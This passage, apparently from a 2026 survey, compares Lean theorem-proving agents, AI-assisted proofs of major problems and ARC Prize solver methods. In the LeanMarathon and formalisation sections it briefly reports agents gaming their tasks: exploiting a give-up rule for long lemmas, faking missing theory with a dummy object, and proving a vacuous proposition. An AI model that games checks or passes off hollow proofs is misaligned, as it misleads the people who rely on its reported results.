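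Many of these problems may be open only because few people have worked on them. Nearly half concern sequences whose OEIS entries list no links or references, and Gemini left out famous problems when it selected the set.

The conjectures that Opus 4.8 settled cost $10 each on average, and the developers of Nexus privately gave Adamczewski a similar estimate for their system. The $10 average excludes the 345 conjectures that Opus 4.8 failed to settle. If each failure used its full $50 budget, the total was about $18,700, or $127 per settled conjecture. Nexus's spending on failures is unknown, so the similar averages do not show that the two systems cost the same per settled conjecture.

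The standard for success may also differ. Experts reviewed the 44 Nexus proofs to confirm that the Lean statements were faithful. Adamczewski used all 492 statements without further checks and notes that mistranslated ones are probably easier to settle. Mistranslation is less of a risk for sequences of whole numbers than for most mathematics, but it does occur elsewhere. For example, h1 quickly disproved a Lean version of the four-dimensional smooth Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem about spheres, because the Lean version left out a standard condition. A second proof checker reduced the Opus 4.8 total only slightly, to 144.

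Adamczewski's comparison of two agent designs is better controlled. One was the plain loop, and the other could also delegate work to subagents, store notes in a permanent memory and keep a to-do list. With the same models and conjectures, neither the extra features nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers made a difference to accuracy.

### LEAP and the problem of weak baselines

Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) built a structured search around Gemini 3.1 Pro, without a specialised prover, and found that it performed much better than the model alone.

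LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly, by writing an argument in English and translating it into Lean. If that fails, it drafts a plan with several lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the theorem from them. The sketch may use `sorry` only in place of the new lemmas' proofs. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, and a language model judges whether they are relevant and easier than the original goal. LEAP then tries to prove each lemma in the same way, and backtracks if a plan fails.

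LEAP stores its plans and lemmas in a graph. Suppose one plan would prove a theorem from lemmas A and B, and another from B and C. If LEAP proves B and then gets stuck on A, it can switch to the second plan and keep B. With an ordinary search tree, it would hold two copies of B and might prove it twice. Kung and colleagues report that the graph performed better than a tree.

LEAP proved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none when it had to write each proof in a single pass, with 128 tries per problem. On Lean-IMO-Bench, a new set of 60 olympiad-style problems, LEAP solved 83.3% of the basic half and 56.7% of the advanced half. Gemini alone solved 20% and 3.3% in 128 tries. Giving Gemini a correct proof in English did not increase the number of problems it solved, so its main difficulty was writing long, correct Lean code rather than finding the mathematical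 idea.

However, a model that never sees an error message is a weak baseline. With the same Gemini model, h1 also proved all twelve Putnam problems, at an average cost of $7.12. LEAP proved all nine of the Erdős problems that Nexus had solved, but so did the basic version of Nexus. These results show that feedback from Lean is very valuable, but they provide little evidence that adding a prescribed plan helps much more. LEAP might still be faster, or do better on Lean-IMO-Bench, where Kung and colleagues' main comparisons did not include a simple loop like h1.

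Goedel-Architect plans a proof as a network of lemmas and assigns them to separate agents. Its developers compared it with a simple tool-using agent that solved 54.5% of 200 PutnamBench problems in 32 attempts each. With the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 problems, or 89% of the full benchmark, in one attempt each at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect's best result with four attempts was 597 problems at $1.47 each. Most of the apparent benefit of planning therefore came from comparing it with a weak simple agent. However, h1 wasn't always cheaper. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cost $6.32 per problem to match a later Goedel-Architect score of 642, compared with $5.80 for Goedel-Architect, which also used a cheaper model.

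### What a simple agent still needs

Simple agents vary widely in performance. On 100 PutnamBench problems, with Gemini 3 Flash and a limit of $20 per problem, h1 solved 69, while the minimal agent that reached 365 on the full benchmark in February 2026 solved 18. The minimal agent writes a complete new proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small changes to a file. In 42% of the minimal agent's failed compilations, the first error was an attempt to load a library file that didn't exist, which h1 avoids by loading the whole library in advance.

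In ablations, h1's score on the same 100 problems fell from 69 to 49 without the tools for searching the library, testing code fragments and inspecting definitions. Restoring any one of the search tools, or the tool for testing code, recovered most of the loss. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, removing the notes between rounds cut the PutnamBench total from 598 to 554.

Having the program rather than the model control when to stop also helps. On FATE-X, a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 63. It solved 73 when given h1's instructions and Lean tools, and h1 itself solved 83. Claude Code received the checker's rejections but could still give up or resubmit the same file, and on one problem it resubmitted the same file 170 times. In h1, a rejection always starts another round of work.

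Like the earlier provers, h1 uses Lean and its library. It also keeps ordinary programs that search the library and enforce the loop, but it leaves the strategy for finding a proof to the model. This is encouraging for anyone who wants results that a computer can check, because the programmed search strategy, which has become less useful, was never needed to guarantee correctness. However, h1's search is harder for people to follow. LEAP's graph shows which lemmas remain unproved and what depends on them, while h1 leaves a working file and a long record of edits.

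### Do the simple agents just have better models?

Simple agents may beat purpose-built search because they use stronger models, which is a serious objection for OEIS Open. Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in February 2026, before GPT-5.5 in April and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Adamczewski did not run the plain agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro or the full Nexus search with Opus 4.8. The increase from 44 to 147 therefore combines a change of model with a change of agent, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

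The objection does not explain the Erdős results. The basic version of Nexus, the full version and h1 all use the same main model. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came out before Google DeepMind published its solutions, so h1 could not have benefited from a model trained on them.

Better models explain why simple agents became competitive when they did. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent for their large search because simple loops performed poorly on competition problems when they were planning it. By the time they ran the comparison, the basic agent could solve all nine Erdős problems. Their failed runs with smaller models suggest that the simple approach works only when the model is capable enough. A more elaborate search might still help weaker models, although adding AlphaProof to a smaller model wasn't enough.

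On FormalQualBench, replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 raised h1's score from 9 to at least 13. MerLean scored 10 with Opus 4.7, so h1's lead shows only that a newer model in a simple harness can beat an older model in a complicated one. Moalla and colleagues accept that MerLean would probably improve with a newer model too, but they expect the gap between the two systems to shrink because newer models learn to plan and divide up proofs without being told to.

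Their results give some support to that prediction. Across 707 benchmark problems, they found only two that a specialised system solved and h1, using the same model, could not. One was the group-theory result on which h1's failed attempts had cost $6,000, and h1 later proved it with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was Erdős problem 125, where timeouts make it impossible to tell whether h1 needed a better search or only a more reliable connection to Lean.

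## Case reports from research mathematics: discovery first, formal proof afterwards

AlphaProof Nexus and h1 write Lean from the start and get feedback from the checker after every edit. But in several of the best-known AI-assisted proofs of 2026, a model, sometimes working with mathematicians, first found the argument in ordinary mathematical language, and a Lean version followed. When a proof is found this way, explicit structure adds no work during the search, only the work of formalising the finished proof.

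### Two proofs found in English

Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent built on Gemini Deep Think, works in natural language. According to Ju and colleagues, one part generates a proof, another checks it and a third revises it. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems without human help. One was problem 1051, posed in 1980. Aletheia proved that if the whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … grow very fast, the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … is irrational.

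This discovery did not involve Lean, and people had to do the checking. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanMarathon* that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions graded in the same project were "meaningfully correct", so for every useful proof, someone had to assess about 14 others. With AlphaProof Nexus, Lean rejected the bad proofs automatically.

AI agents also found a proof for a 2014 problem in commutative algebra before formalising it. Ju and colleagues gave the problem to Rethlas, an agent that writes proofs in English and has a second agent check them for errors. Rethlas searched 13.6 million mathematical statements from papers on the preprint server arXiv and found an obscure result that was key to the proof. A separate agent, Archon, then translated the proof into Lean and filled gaps in both the proof and the papers it cited. Vozpopuli's *Chinese AI is no longer just answering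 prompts* (2026) reports that the formalisation took about 80 hours of agent runtime.

### Fluids that break down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

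OpenAI launched its agents on 1 September 2026. It told some groups to prove that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and passed useful insights from one group to another. A group of about 10,000 agents reached a proof 88 hours after the launch. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it in Lean.

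Formalisation therefore took about 16% of the total time. However, the agents could run code during the search, and OpenAI does not say whether any of them ran Lean.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same equations. They built on a strategy by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which repeatedly adds small, rapid ripples to a flow so that the existing motion amplifies them. Scientific American reports that they used Anthropic's models to work through the possibilities, and by 15 August had a proof for the Euler equations with an outside force, which they verified in Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had heard the key ideas from Buckmaster by phone, wrote on Mastodon on 8 September that the pair had spent the previous few weeks reworking the partly AI-generated arguments into an acceptable form (Tao, 2026). The Lean check probably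 came before the readable proof was finished.

In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blowup without an outside force for Navier–Stokes and, with Matei Coiculescu, for Euler. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) describes the Navier–Stokes strategy. A numerical computation builds an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, and rigorous estimates then turn it into an exact one. Here computation contributed to the argument itself, but through numerical software rather than a proof checker. Both results have a written proof and a Lean version, but Tao does not say which came first.

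### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. It would give the best possible control over how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised a lower bound on the share of these zeros that lie on the predicted line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Claude wrote a paper, which two Anthropic mathematicians validated, and also produced a formal proof. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

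Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November by a different method. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge at length. By his account, the proof started with two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting. Alpöge chose a richer setting that resembled it, and Claude then proposed the decisive step. An older proof of a related result had used polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, a technique with no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of "theta lifts", an existing construction in number theory, and worked out how long the chain should be. Alpöge's account is written in the ordinary language of number theory.

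The published proof exists only in Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it has about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge held back a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages and admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

Alpöge's timeline of the work runs from 6 October to 16 November. If most of the Lean dates from those six weeks, Claude wrote about 400,000 lines a day. At that pace, much of the formalisation probably happened while the details were still being worked out, and Lean's error messages probably helped to shape them. This is a guess, because Alpöge is quoted as saying only that the two "also formalized the arguments".

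Whatever role Lean played in the search, mathematicians would have had no practical way to accept this proof without a checker. People did not already understand it, and *Numina Fuse* estimates that an engineer reading 10,000 lines of Lean a day would need more than four and a half years to read it.

| Proof | How the idea was found | When Lean came in | Lean's role in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
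| Erdős problem 1051 | English, by Aletheia | Afterwards | None |
| 2014 algebra problem | English, by Rethlas | Afterwards | None |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Written mathematics, by OpenAI's agents | Afterwards, for 17 hours | Not disclosed |
| Euler with a force | Mathematicians and language models | Probably before the readable version | Unclear |
| Euler and Navier–Stokes without a force | Mathematicians and language models, with numerical computation for Navier–Stokes | Unclear | Unclear |
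| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician and Claude, in ordinary mathematics | Probably alongside the details | Unclear |

### What it costs to formalise a finished proof

The best figures come from LeanMarathon, a harness that tries to turn a research paper and a list of its main theorems into a complete Lean proof. One agent divides the argument into lemmas and writes each as a Lean statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. A second agent compares the main theorems with their Lean versions. Other agents then prove the lemmas in parallel, starting with those that don't depend on unproved lemmas. If a lemma is found to be false or mistranslated, a repair agent returns to the paper and fixes that part of the plan. An ordinary program accepts or rejects each change to the shared file.

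Zhang and colleagues ran the harness with GPT-5.5 on two 2026 papers whose proofs were found with AI. One generalises Aletheia's result on problem 1051. The harness formalised all seven target theorems. Its Lean version of the first paper has 8,513 lines and contains 111 lemmas and theorems that each needed a proof.

| Run | Target theorems | Lemmas and theorems proved | Cost | Cost per target | Cost per lemma or theorem |
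|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1051 and generalisations | 4 | 111 | $257 | $64 | $2.32 |
| Problem 1196 | 1 | 44 | $189 | $189 | $4.31 |
| Problems 164 and 1217 | 2 | 103 | $624 | $312 | $6.05 |
| Total | 7 | 258 | $1,070 | $153 | $4.15 |

These sums are small next to what a difficult discovery can cost. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But the smaller sums exclude the cost of developing the harness. An earlier version worked on the first paper for about twelve days and proved none of the four targets. Its repair agent could not see the paper, so it invented mathematics that the original proof never used. That version also let agents give up on a lemma if the proof would be too long, and they exploited the rule. Zhang and colleagues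 conclude that both faults had to be fixed, but they fixed them together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each one mattered.

Much of the formalization work is filling in steps that the human authors skipped. The written proof for problem 1217 takes about 62 lines, and the Lean version needed roughly 84 lemmas and theorems. A calculation described as "routine" in the paper became about 14 lemmas, and a step introduced with "an induction gives" became 22 nodes.

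Proving a lemma is much cheaper once someone has stated it correctly and proved the results it depends on. The developers of Numina Fuse, an application for formalising mathematics with AI agents, tested this on 52 lemmas from subjects such as graph theory and topology. Seven general models each made one attempt per lemma and solved between 45 and 52. Including failed attempts, the cost per solved lemma ranged from $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to $0.53 with Claude Opus 4.8. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo solved all 52 at $0.08 each. LeanMarathon's average of $4.15 is nearly eight times the highest of these, partly because it includes planning, review and repair, and partly because its lemmas were harder.

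### How the price has moved since 2024

There seems to be no record of what it cost to formalise the same research paper in 2024 and in 2026, so only rougher comparisons can show the trend. The longest series of cost figures is for competition problems, where systems have to find the proofs as well as write them in Lean. AlphaProof's largest budget, 500 TPU days per Putnam problem, would cost $12,000 even at an assumed price of one dollar per TPU hour, while NEAR AI's agent averaged $0.17 per problem in 2026. The fall is smaller for easy problems, since AlphaProof could already solve some with two TPU minutes each. Earlier exposure to the old exams may also have helped the newer models.

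For research papers, the change is mainly in which proofs systems can formalise at all. Harmonic's Aristotle tried the same two papers as LeanMarathon and failed on both, after more than 40 hours on one and 24 on the other. A few months later, a general model formalised the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

A third example is the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction. Mathematicians had already proved it, and a team used Numina Fuse from May to September 2026 to formalise most of the definitions and main statements. For the last two weeks, one researcher stopped using Fuse and directed Claude agents without it. These agents wrote up to 25,000 new lines of Lean a day, compared with about 10,000 per session for agents inside Fuse on another project. The finished library has about 650,000 lines. As with h1,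 the prescribed workflow became less useful as models improved, but the team kept using Lean.

Gaps in the library that a proof relies on can still hinder formalisation. Zhang and colleagues tried to formalise OpenAI's 2026 disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which needs much algebraic number theory that Mathlib lacks. The agents faked the missing theory by using a dummy object in place of a number field. Lean accepted the dummy, but the run stalled when later steps needed properties it lacked. The Riemann proof suggests that a company with enough computing power can now build a huge amount of missing theory. At LeanMarathon's rate of about 5 cents per line, 17 million lines would cost roughly $800,000, though the true figure could be very different.

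### Is it the right theorem, and the right proof?

Formalising a proof can uncover mistakes. In the first paper, LeanMarathon found a step that assumed a sequence stays above a certain bound throughout a block of positions, although the paper's conditions allowed it to drop below the bound at one of them. The agents repaired the argument, and the theorem still held.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks of a large Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Computers can answer the second and third questions and make a kernel exploit very unlikely. Lean's own checker and four independently written kernels accepted the code for the claimed Riemann proof.

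People still have to answer the first question. This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already contained a definition that mathematicians could read themselves without opening the 17 million lines. The headline was broader than the result, since the "generalised" hypothesis that Alpöge proved covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

Less famous statements are riskier. Lean assigns 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge, so LeanMarathon's first version of problem 1196, which puts an upper limit on a sum, was true even for divergent sums. The agents later added a condition to fix this. In the Kakeya project, one proposition assumed something that can never happen, so an agent could prove it without doing any mathematics. Numina Fuse also cites a test on 227 textbook statements in which the share of one agent's translations that compiled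 was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that were faithful.

Hansen (2026) raises a different objection in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, arguing that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. Hansen also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it is little guide to how hard a particular paper is to translate. The mismatch matters to anyone who reads the prose to learn why the theorem is true, since Lean may have verified a different argument. It doesn't cast doubt on the theorem, provided the final Lean statement is correct.

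### Missing failures and missing comparisons

These cases are a poor sample because companies announce successes and seldom describe searches that found nothing. OpenAI discloses more than most. It ran its agents on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and reports that solving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of their 300 billion output tokens. It gives few details of what the other 170 billion achieved. Estimating the cost of such discoveries from the solved problem alone would leave out those tokens, which is the same mistake as relying on cost per successful attempt in Lean.

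No one repeated any of these searches with the checker added or removed. OpenAI's agents might have finished sooner if Lean had rejected bad lemmas during the search, or they might have wasted days formalising ideas that failed. Aletheia's low success rate suggests that automatic checking would have saved its graders a lot of work, but translating 200 candidate proofs into Lean could have taken as much time as it saved. The cases show that AI systems can find important proofs without searching in a formal language, and can often formalise them afterwards for far less than the cost of the search.

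## ARC Prize contests on fixed hardware, 2024 to 2026

The ARC Prize contests come close to comparing rival systems with equal resources. Entrants upload their code to Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, which runs every entry on the same kind of computer. In 2026 this computer had four NVIDIA L4 graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet connection, so entrants could not call a commercial model. Each run had a limit of twelve hours for 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes of the whole machine per puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, prize-winners must also publish their code.

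Half of the hidden puzzles, called semi-private, set the leaderboard during the contest. The other half, called private, decide the winner.

The contests equalize compute only at run time, so one entrant may submit a network that took weeks to train while another submits a program that needed no training. A solver written for CPUs also gains little from the GPUs provided.

### Enumerating programs for one puzzle

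From 2020 to 2022, most strong entries used enumeration. They tried short programs in a small language, one after another, until one reproduced every example. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, describe a puzzle that suits this method. Coloured dots lie some distance from a grey bar, and each has to slide towards the bar until it touches it and then turn grey. Here is a smaller version, with one red dot (2) and a grey bar (5):

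```
example input    example output
. 2 . .          . . . .
. . . .          . 5 . .
5 5 5 5          5 5 5 5
```

The search first tries one-step programs. "Slide the smaller objects towards the largest" puts the dot in the right place but leaves it red, while "Paint every object grey" corrects the colour without moving the dot. Since no single step reproduces the output, the search tries pairs of steps and finds that sliding and then painting works. It then runs this program on the test grid.

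Program search is difficult because the number of candidate programs grows so fast with their length. If the language offers 100 possible steps, there are 10,000 programs with two steps, a million with three and 100 million with four.

Pruning removes candidates that cannot lead to anything new. In the example, painting first and sliding second gives the same grid as the other order, so the search can drop one of the two, along with every longer program that starts with it. Suppose only 30 of every 100 extensions produce a new result. After three steps the search has 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 different results, so it needs to run 2.7 million four-step programs instead of 100 million. Duplicates are common in practice. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, Nguyen and Trinh (2026) generated 89,600 programs in their own puzzle language. No two had the same structure, but 5,705 duplicated another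 program's behaviour on a fixed set of test grids, and 29,423 more did so after a rotation or reflection.

With learned guidance, a neural network uses the examples to assign each possible step a probability, and the search tries the most probable programs first. If the network gives each of the four correct steps a probability of 0.2, the whole program has a probability of 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The probabilities of all four-step programs add up to 1, so at most 625 of them can have a probability that high, and the search finds the right one within 625 tries. At 0.05 per step, the limit is 160,000. With no guidance, each step has a probability of 0.01, and the limit is the full 100 million. A badly wrong network makes the search take longer than it would with no guidance, because the correct program is among the last tried.

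Evolutionary search also uses near misses. Favole and colleagues give a program partial credit if its output has the right number of objects, or objects of the right shape in the wrong place, then make small changes to the best programs. With two minutes per puzzle, their solver solved 184 of the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It solved 153 when programs got credit only for examples they reproduced exactly, and 107 when it drew programs at random instead of improving earlier ones.

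### Networks that retrain on each puzzle

In 2024 the top private score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, and most entrants used neural networks. The prize-winning team, the ARChitects, scored 53.5% with a language model that writes the answer grid directly as text. The most important step in their method is test-time training, in which the model is trained on each puzzle's examples before solving it.

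NVARC, by Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, won in 2025 with a similar design and scored 24.03% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Nguyen and Trinh, who reran the team's released model, describe each stage. For every puzzle, the system makes 128 variants of the examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring them, and trains a temporary set of extra weights on these. It then gives the network 16 versions of the test grid. For each version, a search builds the answer cell by cell and drops any partial grid whose probability falls to 0.2 or less, so at most four complete grids can remain. The network rates the remaining grids in eight new versions, and the system submits the two with the best combination of rating and frequency as its two attempts.

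NVARC combines a neural network with hand-written code for the rotations, the search and the ranking. But it searches over answer grids rather than programs and never produces an explicit rule for the puzzle, so someone who wants to know why it gave an answer can look only at probabilities.

| Year | Test | Entry | Private score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | The ARChitects | 53.5% | Language model with test-time training |
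| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% | Language model with test-time training |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | The ARChitects | 16.53% | Language model that fills in a masked grid |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | MindsAI | 12.64% | Test-time training |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model | 91.25% | Not described in press reports |

Program writing did badly under these limits in 2025. A system called SOAR had solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles by having a language model write and refine Python programs and then training the model on its own attempts. Trelis spent three months trying to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on the semi-private puzzles, according to *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*. Requiring a readable program for every answer would therefore have lowered a contestant's score by more than 20 points that year, at least with the programs this team could produce.

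### Solvers with no neural network

FairlySymbolic, the evolutionary solver that Favole and colleagues built, has no neural component. It jointly evolves a parser that divides the grid into objects, a program of up to five rules that moves and recolours them, and a projector that draws the result. The choice of parser can make the same picture easier or harder to work with because it determines what counts as an object. If two cells touch only at a corner, for example, one parser treats them as a single shape and another as two. By adjusting the parser, the solver adapts part of its language to the puzzle.

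It solved 110 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles (27.5%) with 64 minutes for each. On ARC-AGI-2, it solved 3 of the 120 public puzzles, and its contest entry scored 2.5% on the semi-private puzzles.

More time would not have helped much. When Favole and colleagues raised the limit from 14 minutes to 64, the solver found programs that fit the examples of 18 more ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but solved only seven more. On ARC-AGI-2 it fitted ten puzzles instead of seven and still solved three. The weak point is choosing between programs that all fit, and it gets worse as programs get longer. These are the results for the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, added up over three runs:

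| Rules in the program | Times a program fitted the examples | Share also right on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 100% |
| 1 | 296 | 95% |
| 2 | 103 | 77% |
| 3 | 80 | 64% |
| 4 or more | 62 | 47% |

Part of the decline may come from harder puzzles needing longer programs, but the decline is a serious problem for ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles usually combine several rules. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, a program that draws lines from isolated cells matched all four examples but joined extra cells in the test grid that should have stayed apart. No example contained such cells, so the examples could not rule out the program.

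Other failures come from gaps in FairlySymbolic's language. For example, one puzzle contains a colour legend, a small key that shows how to recolour the other shapes, and the language has no direct way to look something up in a legend. In 55 runs with various settings, FairlySymbolic never solved 192 of the 400 training puzzles. Favole and colleagues rightly don't attribute all 192 failures to the language, because nobody has checked how many of those puzzles it can express.

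AlexNot, the solver by Case and Danger, solved 16 of the same 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), compared with three for FairlySymbolic. It used only 30 processor-seconds, or about $0.000035, per puzzle. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. Accuracy without a neural network therefore depends a good deal on the solver.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half, partly on the examples from the puzzles it would be tested on. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. At AlexNot's price per processor-second, FairlySymbolic's 27.5% on the same set would cost about $1.80, so the transformer is better and cheaper. On ARC-AGI-2 the order is reversed, with 7% for the transformer and 13.33% for AlexNot, which can process all 120 puzzles for less than half a cent.

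Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC. AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, so the pair fits within the twelve-hour limit. Together they scored 31.53% on the leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better combined. They may be right, but the gain is small. The fair baseline is NVARC's score on the semi-private puzzles, which averaged 28.96% over four runs by Nguyen and Trinh, rather than its private score of 24.03%. Against that baseline, the combination gained 2.6 points, or about three puzzles. Repeated runs of identical NVARC setups varied with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and taking the best of five runs adds about 2.3 points by chance.

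The gain is also smaller than the roughly 9.5 points AlexNot would add if it solved 13.33% of the hidden puzzles and its successes were independent of NVARC's. Perhaps the two systems mostly solve the same easy puzzles, or AlexNot does worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones.

### Why public and hidden scores differ

Case and Danger describe AlexNot's public score as on par with the top three private scores of 2025. One reason to be cautious about that comparison is the small size of the public set. AlexNot's 16 successes in 120 give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21%, which includes both the second- and third-place scores.

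Anyone can also download the public puzzles with their answers, and networks are trained on them, sometimes deliberately. Nguyen and Trinh included all 120 in the training data of their best NVARC variant and point out that this made its score on those puzzles meaningless. ARC Prize (2025) found a subtler case while testing Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained grids of plain numbers with no mention of colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

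People can also overfit a solver that has no neural network, so its score on the puzzles that guided its design can be a very poor predictor of its score on others. Favole and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles, to find operations missing from their solver's language. Adding them raised its ConceptARC score from 36.9% to 99.4%. Some of the improvement carried over to ARC-AGI-1, where the solver went from 73 evaluation puzzles solved to 110. On the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it still solved three.

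The contest computer also affects scores. Most developers test on public puzzles without a time limit. Nguyen and Trinh's base version of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, scored 50% to 54% under those conditions. It scored 19% to 27% with similar allowances on the contest machine because it ran out of time.

A system's scores on public and semi-private puzzles can agree closely when the test conditions are similar and the system has not overfitted. A later version of the Qwen system scored about 44.5% on public puzzles and 44.03% on semi-private ones with nearly the same time plan. FairlySymbolic scored 2.5% on both. The solver in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), which was not limited to contest hardware, scored 76.1% on public puzzles and 72.9% on semi-private ones, although one of its parts changed between the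 tests. Scores on two hidden sets can also differ by a few points. In 2025, NVARC's makers reported 27.64% on hidden puzzles, and their official private score was 24.03%.

### What program checking added, and what scheduling added

The work by Nguyen and Trinh is the most detailed account of how a score on this hardware comes about. They made 189 runs on the hidden puzzles with three open models, and recorded what changed from one run to the next. Their Qwen3.8-27B system rose from 26.81% to 44.03% on the semi-private puzzles in these steps:

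| Change | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct reasoning | +1.38 |
| One request per attempt instead of two, and faster text generation | +5.42 |
| A program after each answer, checked on the examples | +3.61 |
| Compressed weights and extra repair passes | −0.97 |
| A longer first attempt | +0.83 |
| A new schedule for the twelve hours | +6.95 |

In the program check, the model must write the rule as a Python function after giving its answer grid. The system runs the function on all the examples. If the function reproduces every one, the system runs it on the test grid and ranks the result ahead of the model's direct answer.

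Nguyen and Trinh ran the starting version twice and got the same score, but ran each later version only once. They estimate that two single runs must differ by about 5.4 points before the difference is meaningful, so the 3.61-point gain from program checking could be chance. A test on public puzzles makes that less likely. Two long attempts by the base model scored 49.86% with direct answers alone, and 54.03% when answers from checked programs could also compete for the two answer slots. A gain of about four points in both settings is probably real. Program checking also takes little extra computation, since in another test the programs made up only 4.5% of the text the model generated.

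An earlier version of the same idea used a separate request for the program, so the model had to reread about 55,000 tokens each time, which took 1.8 of the twelve hours. The score fell from 26.81% to 21.39%, though two other settings also changed in that run.

The saved attempts also allow an estimate of how many correct answers would be lost by accepting only checked programs. In 344 attempts, the model's direct grid was right 123 times (36%). The model also wrote 98 programs that reproduced all the examples, and 76 of those were right on the test grid. Accepting only these programs would therefore cut the number of correct answers by more than a third, from 123 to 76. However, 78% of the accepted answers would be right, and each would come with a rule that a person can read. The loss might be smaller with a system designed for programs, because here the model wrote each one in a single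 try after it had already settled on an answer. Passing three examples is still a much weaker check than passing in Lean.

Better use of time contributed more than the programs did. The machine can generate about 21 million tokens in twelve hours, or roughly 62,000 for each of about 340 test grids. When the model finished reasoning on its own, its attempts were right between 42% and 86% of the time, depending on their length. Only 8% were right when the system had to cut the model off and force an answer. Setting a long limit for every grid doesn't solve this, because many grids then get no answer, and one such run scored 18.89%. The successful schedule started a first attempt of up to 56,000 tokens for every grid before it began any second attempt, and limited second attempts to 32,000.

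The two changes that mainly saved or reallocated time account for 12.4 of the 17.2 points, and program checking for 3.6. Like program checking, the scheduler is explicit structure in a sense, since people wrote it and can read it. But it contains no information about any puzzle, and it would help a system that never wrote a program just as much.

Nguyen and Trinh got their best score, 56.67%, with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger model that uses only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, at a time. Memory was the obstacle, so they removed 216 of the 512 experts in each layer to make room for many more parallel attempts. Together with several other changes, this raised the score from 25% to 53.33%. They then let the model test a draft program up to twice while it was still reasoning and see where it went wrong. Two runs with this tool scored 54.44% and 55.28%, and a third with a smaller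 token limit scored 56.67%. In a full rehearsal on public puzzles, the system solved one more of the 172 test grids with the tool than without it, so the tool probably added little beyond the system's existing final check.

### Why 12,000 synthetic rules did not help

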